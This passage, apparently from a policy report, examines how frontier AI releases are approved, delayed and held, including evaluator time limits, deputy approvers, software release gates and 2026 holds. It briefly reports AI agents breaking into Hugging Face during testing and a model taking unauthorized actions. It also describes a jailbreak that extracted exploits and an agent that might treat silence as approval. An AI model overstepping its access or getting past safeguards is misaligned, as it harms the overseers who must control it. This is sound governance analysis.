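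Outsource Accelerator reported that OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still evaluated its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said OpenAI had struck "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The reply is reasonable for tests that already exist. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, and OpenAI updates its models too often for people to repeat every test by hand. But automation helps much less with new kinds of tests, laboratory studies, and experts' searches for unexpected weaknesses. It also does not give an advisory group more time to read the results. Before GPT-4o's release, the preparedness team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that its time for analysis would be limited.

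### How long outside evaluators get

More recent evidence comes from the system cards that developers publish about their models and from evaluators' reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the access times that these documents disclose. An AI model did most of the research and the blogger only spot-checked it, so anyone relying on a single figure should check it against the original document. The list also omits the many evaluations whose length nobody disclosed.

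| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
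| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a steady decline since 2023. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, well before the Financial Times report, but three weeks with GPT-5 almost a year later. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imprecise, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before that launch but did not state how long each of them had access.

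The table shows that most evaluators got far less than 20 business days. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release. A short window doesn't prove a breach, because the Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period and doesn't require developers to use these particular evaluators. But it does limit what an evaluator can find. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually detect obvious vulnerabilities with existing tools but lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

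An evaluator given too little time may decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic launched on 5 February. Apollo declined because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. This was honest and more useful than a hurried pass. If Anthropic had needed Apollo's sign-off to launch, the schedule alone would have made it impossible to get.

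The compilation stops in April 2026, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Later evidence is mixed. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let the UK's institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot METR ran in March that gave evaluators access to a developer's live internal systems. An evaluator already inside the company could learn its systems before the freeze, leaving more of the 20 days for testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that independent organizations have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

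Evaluators have recently had between three working days and three weeks for their work. Those are the periods that companies offered, so a developer should ask its evaluators how long they actually need.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a review of 20 business days that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the released one. Short reviews have the same problem if testers start before the model is finished. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Outsource Accelerator reported that former OpenAI staff have criticized the company for testing such earlier versions instead of the final ones.

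Testing before the freeze is still worth doing because it reveals problems while developers have time to fix them. Testing after launch can help them correct the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, outside testers had access to various versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, although it launched in mid-May. Neither kind of testing can replace a test of the version that the approver is about to release.

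Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, and said its own outside testing campaign had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. That slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI's campaign included outside testers, but the institute did not complete its retest, which was the independent check.

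Repeating every test after every change would make a freeze impossible to keep. A developer could adapt a rule that the EU Code uses to compare a new model with one whose full assessment found the risks acceptable. The Code treats the new model as similarly safe if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
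- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

If a late change meets all three conditions, the earlier results can probably stand. Otherwise, the affected tests should start again. The report should identify the exact version that each evaluator tested, and someone outside the launch team should compare those versions with the one about to be released.

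### Safety reports that follow the release

The public safety report is often the last document a team finishes, so it is easy to postpone. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Other companies had published their reports months after releasing the models, or not at all. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them this pattern showed that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

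When a public report comes out after launch, outsiders cannot tell whether the approver had a full internal report that only needed editing and redaction, or whether the company launched first and wrote up the tests afterwards. The second case is serious because someone accepted the residual risk before anyone had described it. The approver should have the full internal report before deciding, and the public version should be ready before launch.

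Developers can schedule a release so that the safety review has time to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) accompanied that model's release in April, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, the day the model was released.

### Signs that the date is driving the review

The earliest sign that a review may not finish in time is a launch date set before there is a test plan. Employees could have noticed this with GPT-4o when they were invited to the launch party. A company can avoid the problem by not announcing a date until the review has ended. Sales teams and partners need notice, but the company can give them a range of dates and explain what it depends on. Amodei did something similar in November when he said that Anthropic might extend its training delay if he was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, as CyberScoop reported.

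A later sign is that a step gets shorter and nobody can give a technical reason. The advisory group may get two days instead of five, or an evaluator may get the model a week late with the same due date. The lead reviewer should be able to extend the review once, for perhaps ten working days, without the launch team's consent. The reviewer should give the reason in writing, and the senior person who rules on overdue sign-offs should decide on any further extension. If an evaluator says the time was too short to reach a conclusion, the company should record the review as incomplete.

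A plan that has the last test ending on Friday and the launch on Monday works only if the model passes. Every launch plan should include enough time for one failed test, and the launch team should not be able to use that time to finish the model late. If training runs over by a week, the release should move back by a week.

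## When the approver cannot be reached

Even a schedule with room for a failed test needs someone available to sign at the end. The approver may be on a plane, may have left the company, or may work for a government that has run out of money. The right response depends mainly on how long the absence will last and whether anyone else already has the authority to sign. In each case, the launch team should confirm that the request arrived, try the approver's listed channels, and then contact the deputies in a fixed order. If nobody on the list can act, the team should hold the release until someone can.

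### Working down the list

A delivery receipt shows only that a server accepted the message. The approver may never have seen it, so a person needs to confirm that the request arrived. The launch team should also ask whether the approver can open the evidence, because the review can't start if the link is broken.

Each approver should agree in advance on how colleagues can reach them and how long to wait at each step, for instance an hour by message and then 30 minutes by phone. At least one channel, such as a personal phone number, should still work if the others fail. Company email and chat often share a login, so an approver locked out of one has probably lost both.

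The company should fix the order of the deputies so that a launch manager can't pick the one most likely to agree. For the same reason, the search ends with the first deputy who takes up the request, even if that deputy reads the evidence and refuses to sign off.

Contact lists go out of date, so somebody should test them every few months by calling everyone on them without warning. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority to concentrate on continuously attacking and assessing its own safeguards. That is a reasonable way to find a weak filter, but it won't reveal that a deputy has changed jobs.

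### What makes a deputy's signature worth the original

A deputy's sign-off is as good a safeguard as the approver's only if the deputy is equally able to refuse, so the company should name the deputy before it knows which release will need one. An executive who chooses a deputy on the morning of a launch already knows that approval would be convenient and probably knows which candidates would approve.

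The deputy also needs enough expertise to disagree with the people presenting the evidence. A lawyer might be able to stand in for an executive who weighs the release as a whole, but not for a biologist who judges whether a laboratory procedure would work. The deputy should get all the evidence the approver would have had, and time to read it, because someone who has read only a short summary can't vouch for the evidence behind it.

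Finally, the deputy must not be responsible for the launch. A product head whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to sign that is unrelated to safety. OpenAI lets its chief executive designate someone to decide but publishes none of these conditions.

A small developer may have only two people who understand biological weapons, both of whom worked on the model. It can appoint an outside expert as deputy, or accept that launches will be delayed whenever its one reviewer is ill.

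Deputies may be more cautious than the approvers they stand in for, because they risk blame for a bad release and get little credit for a good one. Some will hold releases that the approver would have let through. If the approver is on a flight that lands that afternoon, the delay usually does little harm.

### Vacant posts, missing quorums and conflicts of interest

A deputy is a good solution for a few days, but nobody knows when a vacancy will end. After perhaps two weeks, the company should have someone outside the launch choose an acting approver for a fixed term. The deputy on the existing list should still decide any request that is already pending, because otherwise the company could appoint a new approver to get a particular answer.

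Government testing bodies have vacancies too. When Chris Fall stepped down as director of the federal AI testing center, a Commerce Department spokesperson told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as the center's acting director. The center reports directly to the NIST director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. As long as one person holds both posts, a developer that can't get an answer from the acting director and goes one level up will reach the same person. To escalate the problem to someone else, it would need a contact elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

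A committee has a quorum if enough members take part for its decision to count. Suppose a safety committee has seven members and a quorum of four. Two are ill, and two must step aside because they built the model. The remaining three can advise but can't approve the release. The committee's secretary should ask whether the sick members can join by video, then call alternates, whom the company should have chosen as carefully as any deputy. If the committee still lacks a fourth member, the secretary sets a new date and the release waits. The company should not temporarily lower the quorum or count an absent member as a yes. Letting a chair decide for the group, as OpenAI does, avoids the deadlock but replaces the group's judgment with one person's.

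An approver with a conflict of interest is easy to reach and may be eager to sign, so the launch team has little reason to object. Almost everyone at an AI company may own shares in it, so owning shares can't disqualify an approver by itself. A sensible rule would exclude anyone who runs the launch, led the training of the model, or earns more if it ships on time. The approver should declare the conflict in writing and hand the request to the deputy. If the approver disputes that there is a conflict, someone outside the launch team should decide. OpenAI's decision procedure has no rule on when an approver should step aside, although any employee may report a suspected violation of the framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy.

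A launch team could also allege a conflict of interest to remove a strict reviewer. Anything the reviewer has already written should therefore stay in the file, and the deputy should have to answer it.

### Nobody approves their own request

A sign-off is useful because it comes from someone other than the person who wants the release. If the launch manager supplies it, the file records only the manager's opinion, even if the manager is honest and right about the model. The same is true if the manager relays the approval in a message such as "she told me by phone that it's fine". The request should stay open until the approver confirms the decision from their own account.

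The same restriction should apply to automated release systems and to AI agents that run them. A script that writes "approved" when a timer runs out creates a record of a judgment that nobody made. An agent could do this less obviously, for example by reading a reviewer's "no comments so far" as consent. An automated system may send reminders, call the next deputy, verify signatures and place a hold. It should not have access to approvers' signing credentials, so that a mistaken inference can't become an approval.

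### The Tuesday launch, hour by hour

In the invented example, the company's rules make the biology report binding, and the executive both signs for the release and decides what happens when a review is overdue. The launch is set for 10:00 on Tuesday, headquarters time. If any required signature is missing at 08:00, the launch is off. The government testers have until Thursday, and their agreement does not require the company to wait.

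| Time | Who acts | What happens | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 17:00 | Launch coordinator | The biology report is due but has not come. The coordinator emails the evaluator's project lead and gets no reply. | Report late, reason unknown |
| Monday 09:00 | Launch coordinator | The project lead doesn't pick up the phone. The evaluator's second contact confirms that the team has the final model, but a broken machine has delayed two tests until Thursday. | Review incomplete; the reason, the new date and who gave them |
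| Monday 17:00 | Executive | The executive has the file and promises a ruling by 20:00. | Ruling due at 20:00 |
| Monday 20:00 | Launch coordinator | No ruling has come. The executive's office explains that he took an earlier flight and lands at 13:00 on Tuesday. | Executive unreachable until 13:00 |
| Monday 20:15 | Launch coordinator | The first deputy, the head of security, does not answer messages or calls for 45 minutes. | Time and channel of each attempt |
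| Monday 21:00 | Second deputy | The head of safety research answers, confirms that she has no part in the launch, and receives the full file. | Authority passes to her until the executive returns |
| Tuesday 07:00 | Second deputy | She signs a hold because the biology condition is not met. | Hold, reason, and what would end it |
| Tuesday 07:15 | Release engineers | They cancel the scheduled release, and the coordinator tells customer support and partners. | Time of cancellation |
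| Tuesday 13:00 | Executive | He lands, reads the log and takes back his authority. The hold remains. | Authority returns to him |

The executive would have lacked the biology report even at his desk, though the launch team may blame the flight. Waiting from Tuesday to Thursday costs $6 million at the $3 million a day assumed earlier, well below the $35 million the review was worth.

If neither deputy had answered, the launch would have been cancelled automatically at 08:00. Cancelling two hours before the planned launch gives engineers time to stop scheduled jobs and partners time to withdraw announcements.

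### Release credentials that need two people

These rules are of little use if one engineer can publish the model alone. A company can prevent this by requiring two people to authorize a release, each with a credential the other may not hold. This requirement should cover every route to users, including the storage from which staff could upload the weights.

Two people from the launch team could pass the software's check without serving the purpose of the rule, so at least one credential should belong to someone on the safety side. Deputies need credentials of their own, because otherwise people will share passwords the first time someone is ill. Two people can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading summary.

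### Software gates that refuse or allow

A company can also have its software check for the sign-off. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, the control server can send a requested change to a separate program called an admission webhook, which allows or rejects it. A developer could write a webhook that looks up the signed approvals and rejects any new model version that lacks one.

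The program that looks up the approver's signature may itself be unreachable. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two settings for this. The server rejects the request under "Fail" (failing closed) and lets it through under "Ignore" (failing open). The server waits 10 seconds for the program by default, and an operator can set the limit anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds. The limit applies only to the program, so the human approver can still take days.

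"Fail" is the default in Kubernetes, but products that run on it may have a different default. An older version of KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program are running, installs its webhooks with "Ignore", according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*. Staff should check the setting in every product they use, and test it by switching off the checking program and trying to release a dummy model.

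Kubernetes also counts requests that the checker rejected separately from those rejected because the checker could not be reached. A webhook can include an explanation with its rejection. A release gate could likewise report whether the biology approval is missing or the biologist refused it.

Under "Fail", the server rejects even good changes while the checker is down. iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay — the webhook that froze the cluster* describes for trainees an extreme case at the software company Jetstack. Automatic repairs restarted the machines that ran a webhook's checking program. The webhook was set to "Fail" and covered a broad range of changes, so the server rejected every change, including those needed to bring the checker back.

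Switching to "Ignore" would have prevented this, but on a release gate it would allow a model to be released whenever the checker crashed. It is safer to narrow the gate, which should cover model releases but not its own repair or changes that only restrict or withdraw a model. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends exempting the part of the system where the webhook runs and running several copies of the webhook. It also suggests "Ignore" for webhooks that modify requests, followed by a separate check of the final state. Similarly, a release could proceed when a tool that fills in labels is unavailable, as long as it is blocked when the last check before the model reaches users is unavailable.

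Anyone who can change a release gate's failure setting from "Fail" to "Ignore" can release a model without a signature. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to limit who can edit webhook settings, and changes to a release gate's settings need at least the same two-person control as the release itself.

### Emergency overrides

Some systems include a deliberate way to bypass the gate, often called "break glass" after the pane over a fire alarm. In one example in the Kubernetes documentation, the server skips the check for users with a "breakglass" permission. The server never contacts the checking program, so that program has no record of the override. The company must log the override somewhere else, preferably where the people who use it can't edit the entry.

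An override for model releases should require two people, one of them senior enough to answer for the decision. Before they act, they should describe the emergency and name the missing sign-off in writing. Their override access should expire within hours, and the system should alert the absent approver and the board's safety committee at once. The log must read "released without biology approval", because an override does not count as approval. Someone who took no part in the decision should review it within a few days and have the power to order the model's withdrawal.

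Such emergencies should be rare, and a missed launch date is not one. A separate rule already covers urgent fixes that only restrict a model. An override would therefore mainly serve cases where withholding a new model does serious harm, for example if hospitals need it to stop a cyberattack in progress.

An override stops working as a safeguard when it is used often. People will ask what happened if a company uses it for one release in 40, but by the time it has done so for 15, product teams start to plan on it, reviewers learn that their deadlines don't matter, and whoever examines the cases afterwards starts copying the previous explanation. The company could set a limit, say two overrides a year, after which the board must find out why they are happening. The reason may be an overworked reviewer or a sign-off requirement that covers trivial changes, both of which the company can fix.

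### When the institution stops working: the 2025 shutdown

If a whole institution shuts down, the approver's deputies are unavailable too. The US government shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025, after Congress failed to agree on funding. The effect on companies that depended on federal agencies varied widely from one agency to another.

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By law the statement can take effect automatically after 20 days, but companies usually include a "delaying amendment", which postpones this until the SEC declares the statement effective. According to Gibson Dunn's *Initial Impacts of the Government Shutdown on SEC Operations*, the SEC announced that it would not act on requests to declare statements effective after 5:30 p.m. on the last day before the government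 shutdown. Its filing system stayed open, but the few remaining staff handled only questions about fees and emergency filing relief.

Companies could still remove the delaying amendment and let the 20 days run. Goodwin's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Updates Guidance* (2025) explains that SEC staff made this easier on 9 October by promising not to recommend enforcement against companies that left out certain price information, even though the rule permitting such omissions covered only registration statements that the SEC had declared effective. Skadden (2025) told clients that initial public offerings could now proceed, but each company should consider whether the route suited it.

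This was failing open, but only for companies that chose it, and under a law that already specified what would happen if the SEC did not act. Companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown* (2025), though that total doesn't show how many took effect automatically. When the staff returned on 13 November, they faced a backlog that included reviews they had started but not finished, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025).

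Drug companies had no such route for new products. *Shutdown* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that the FDA would not accept any submission that required a fee until its funding resumed. The agency could still review applications it already had, according to BioPharma Dive. While it had user fees left over from earlier years, it could also accept submissions that needed no fee, including applications to start human trials (The Pharma Letter, *Non-fee FDA submissions update*, 2025). A trial can begin if the FDA does not object, so it mattered that the agency still had staff who could. A company about to file for approval to sell a new drug had to wait unless it was exempt from the fee.

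Much less is known about federal AI testing during those weeks. *Shutdown plans* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the Commerce Department planned to cut NIST's working staff from 3,426 to 1,183. Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025) quotes the department's plan, under which most NIST research would stop but "certain activities" of the AI center "may continue" if they were not funded by annual appropriations. The plan did not specify which activities. In its public notice, the Department of Commerce (2025) promised to keep critical national security functions running but did not mention AI tests. None of these sources shows whether a test of an unreleased model stopped halfway.

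The department also laid off staff during the shutdown, although a judge temporarily blocked the firings. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported fewer than 40 layoffs at NIST, in programs for manufacturers and business performance, outside the AI center. But at the department's export-control bureau, those affected included staff who dealt with Silicon Valley and answered compliance questions. A company's contact may therefore not return after a shutdown.

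### What to agree with a government tester beforehand

A developer that works with CAISSI should settle these questions while the office is open. The center has already renegotiated earlier agreements, as NIST announced in May 2026, so the terms can change. An agreement should cover at least the following:

- **The clock.** Whether the test window pauses or keeps running during a shutdown, and the last hour at which the testers can act before one begins.
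- **Money and people.** Which parts of the test have funding that would survive, who would stay at work, and who replaces a contact on furlough.
- **Partial results.** What the testers will hand over before they stop, including any serious flaw they have found but not yet written up.
- **Access.** Who disables the testers' accounts and secures any copy of the model while the office is empty.
- **The launch.** Whether the company may release the model without the result, how it will describe the unfinished test, and whether testing resumes after release.

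The company should also decide how long it would wait. On the figures in the earlier example, waiting breaks even at about 12 days, or 23 for open weights. The 2025 shutdown lasted longer than either, but nobody knew on the first day how long it would last. A better plan is to line up a second evaluator who could finish the work. For many risks, this might be the UK's AI Security Institute or a private laboratory. There may be no substitute for tests that rely on classified information, so a developer whose model needs such a test should try to finish it before the government's funding is due to expire.

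## Holding a release, and what can be released meanwhile

In the invented example, the second deputy signed a hold at 07:00 on Tuesday because the biology report had not arrived. A hold without written terms can easily end for the wrong reason, such as the launch team pressuring the signer into lifting it or people forgetting what the company was waiting for. In the meantime, a partial release is reasonable if the people who get the model are unlikely to cause or suffer the harm that the hold is meant to prevent.

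### What to write down

The deputy's notice could look like this.

| Entry | What the deputy writes |
|---|---|
| What is missing | The biology report on the final model. Two tests are unfinished because a machine broke. |
| What the hold covers | The public launch, by app and programming interface. Employees keep the access they already have. |
| Who can end it | The executive, or the second deputy if he is away. |
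| What would end it | A finished report that finds no serious biological risk under the launch safeguards, and the signature of someone who has read it. |
| Next review | Thursday at 17:00, when the evaluator expects to have finished the tests. |
| What customers hear | We have postponed the launch because a safety review is unfinished. The current model will keep working. We will write again by Friday. |
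| What staff hear | The same, plus which report is missing, who may use the model and where to send questions. |

The condition for ending the hold needs the most careful wording. If the deputy wrote only "until the biology report arrives", the company could launch even if the report was alarming. A condition also works better than a date. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A team in that position can return to its product sooner by finishing the safety work, whereas if the company had only set a return date, the team could have waited for it without finishing.

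Thursday's review does not commit the company to launching that day. If the tests are still unfinished, the executive schedules another review within the maximum hold period the company fixed in advance. The company may let many people place a hold, but only those named in the notice should be able to end it. Before they do, they should check again that the model on the server is the version the evaluator tested.

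Customers mostly need to know which product is late and when they will hear more. The company shouldn't offer a new launch date before it has the report, or disclose how testers got past a filter until engineers have fixed it. Staff need a fuller account so that salespeople don't make up a date. Any announcement should also name the step that is on hold, so that nobody mistakes a delay in training for a delay in release, as CyberScoop did with Anthropic's training delay in November.

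### Internal use, vetted partners and reduced capabilities

Keeping a model inside the company protects well against misuse, because employees are few and identifiable, and hardly any of them would use the model for something like building a biological weapon. But restricting it to internal use does little to protect against a model that exceeds its instructions, which can do harm wherever it runs. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

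An unreleased model may also help design its successor before its own assessment is finished. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to limit this, though it exempts safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones.

A developer can instead give the model to vetted partners. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release publicly because of its hacking ability. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic offered the model to selected technology partners under a program called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. This partial release was the purpose of the hold, since the partners used the time to make the eventual spread of such models less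 dangerous.

The remaining risk is that someone steals a partner's account or a partner's employee misuses the model. This risk grows with the number of partners. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A developer should limit the number of partners when the preview starts, and treat any expansion beyond that limit as a new release that needs its own sign-off.

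A developer can give many more people access to a model by reducing its capabilities, either by removing a tool, such as internet access, or by training and filtering the model to refuse certain requests. Removing a tool is more reliable, because a model with no network connection can't attack a network whatever the user types. A filter leaves the ability in place, and somebody may find a way around it. Neither method is much use against a general tendency, such as dishonesty, that could show up in any task.

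A partial release lowers the daily cost of waiting, so the break-even rule lets the company hold the rest for longer. The danger is that people will use the partial release to argue for a full one. After three weeks without incident at 20 banks, someone will suggest that this shows the model is safe, although banks have no reason to ask about pathogens and so their use doesn't test that risk.

### Stricter safeguards as a precaution: Claude Opus 4

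A company that doesn't yet know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can release it with the safeguards required above that threshold, if they are ready. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and Opus 4 was its first model under ASL-3. Evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a remark from TIME by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, about someone trying to make a dangerous virus: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it released the model under the stricter protections without waiting to settle the question. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at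 Anthropic* describes these protections as overlapping layers, each of which may be imperfect. One layer is "constitutional classifiers", separate AI systems that scan conversations with the model for dangerous material.

Releasing the model with strict filters is usually the best partial option, because the public gets nearly the whole product and the company doesn't have to win an argument about an uncertain measurement. If later tests show that the model is less dangerous than feared, the company can loosen the filters. The main drawback is that the filters block some users' harmless questions.

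In the invented example, the method would help with the late biology report only if the evaluator is judging how strong the safeguards need to be. The company could then assume the worse answer and launch with the stronger safeguards. If the evaluator is testing whether those safeguards work, the company still has to wait.

The company must also be able to show that the model doesn't need the next safety level. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. Obsolete objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including its early-warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3, and had not publicly done so. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete granted the point about thresholds, but the warning tests were still missing. The objection is serious, because a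 company that wants to show a model is safely below a threshold should have decided beforehand what would count as approaching it.

### Five holds in 2026

The 2026 cases differ in what was actually missing.

| Hold | Missing approval or failed test | Available meanwhile | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | Both: an export license, after outside researchers got past a safeguard | Anthropic's other models; Mythos 5 for some trusted American organizations from 26 June | The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
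| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | Approval: the government's agreement to a wider launch | GPT-5.6 for a small vetted group | Public release on 9 July |
| The strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | Test: OpenAI found critical hacking ability | Astra without advanced cyber help | Still restricted; a specialized model went to selected customers on 5 November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, announced 28 September | Test: poor results on honesty and staying within scope | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI dropped the release and kept the base model for further training |
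| Training of Anthropic's next model, announced 30 November | Neither: Anthropic raised its own standard | Anthropic's existing models | Due to end in January, but Anthropic may extend it |

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations. No required sign-off was outstanding. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

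Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak. With it, Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities and in one case supplied an exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It turned the models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each customer's nationality.

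The order was a poor hold notice. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company therefore had to work out for itself what would satisfy the officials.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because, in the demonstration it reviewed, the technique exposed a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that recalling models over flaws of this size would stop nearly all new releases, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. The Center for AI Safety saw more merit in the government's position. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly, so Fable might pose a similar risk if users could easily get past its safeguards.

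The Center's argument depends on how much a jailbreak unlocks. The details Anthropic gave suggest that this one unlocked little, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. The two sides also had no common measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic later pointed out that no agreed framework existed and published a draft of one. With such a framework, officials could have specified which level of severity justifies a withdrawal and what a developer must show to end it.

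Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* claims that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that testers at the federal center, then still called CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The Commerce Department then told Anthropic in a letter that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

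The evidence that ended the hold therefore concerned only one known technique. It did not show that the model would resist others, and Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. The fix also made Fable 5 block more harmless coding requests, which were passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained of blocked answers to basic biology questions.

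Mythos 5 came back four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended, even though it had fewer safeguards. This didn't defeat the purpose of keeping a hacking tool from strangers, because Mythos 5's users were trusted American organizations, while Fable 5 was open to anyone. It is less certain that the hold protected anybody. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to GPT-5.5 that evening.

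### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

The US government asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6 before its launch. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman had told employees that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners, whose details it gave to the authorities but not to the public.

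The missing approval in this case was not required by law, and nobody has announced a failed test. Officials wanted early access to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the model was in wide use, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The timing was at least sensible, because a limit set before launch avoids the kind of disruption Fable 5's customers faced when they lost access to it three days after its public release.

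OpenAI agreed to the request because it saw this as the quickest way to a broad release, but it objected to the method. In a post that TechCentral quotes, Altman accepted extensive safety testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers." The company argued that the process kept useful tools from developers, businesses, international partners, and security professionals who could use them for defense. It did not want this level of government control to become permanent.

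Altman is right to distinguish testing a model from approving its customers. Testing may find a flaw that the developer can fix, but an official who approves customers one by one can also reward an ally or punish a critic. If the list is secret, outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. However, OpenAI would have picked its partners partly for commercial reasons, and the government may know that a particular company has spies on its network. It would be better for the developer to propose customers under published criteria, and for officials to give a written reason for any rejection.

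The public does not know what the government tested, how it judged customers or why it agreed to the wider release. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the preview, but a developer's presentation is not an independent test. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions reports that administration officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, so the government may have tested the models without publishing the results.

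This makes it hard to judge the hold. Limiting the model to a small vetted group was consistent with keeping it away from attackers. If officials wanted the two weeks for testing, outsiders can't tell whether they did any, or whether the model released to the public on 9 July was any safer than the one OpenAI had ready in June. The hold may also have been too broad. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes a preview of all three models in the GPT-5.6 family: the most advanced, Sol, the mid-tier Terra, and the low-cost Luna. If officials were worried mainly about Sol, they could have let OpenAI release the two weaker models to the public.

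### GPT-6 Astra and its cyber functions

After OpenAI found in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it paused its largest training run for a few weeks, tightened its security and ran more tests. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The same month, however, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

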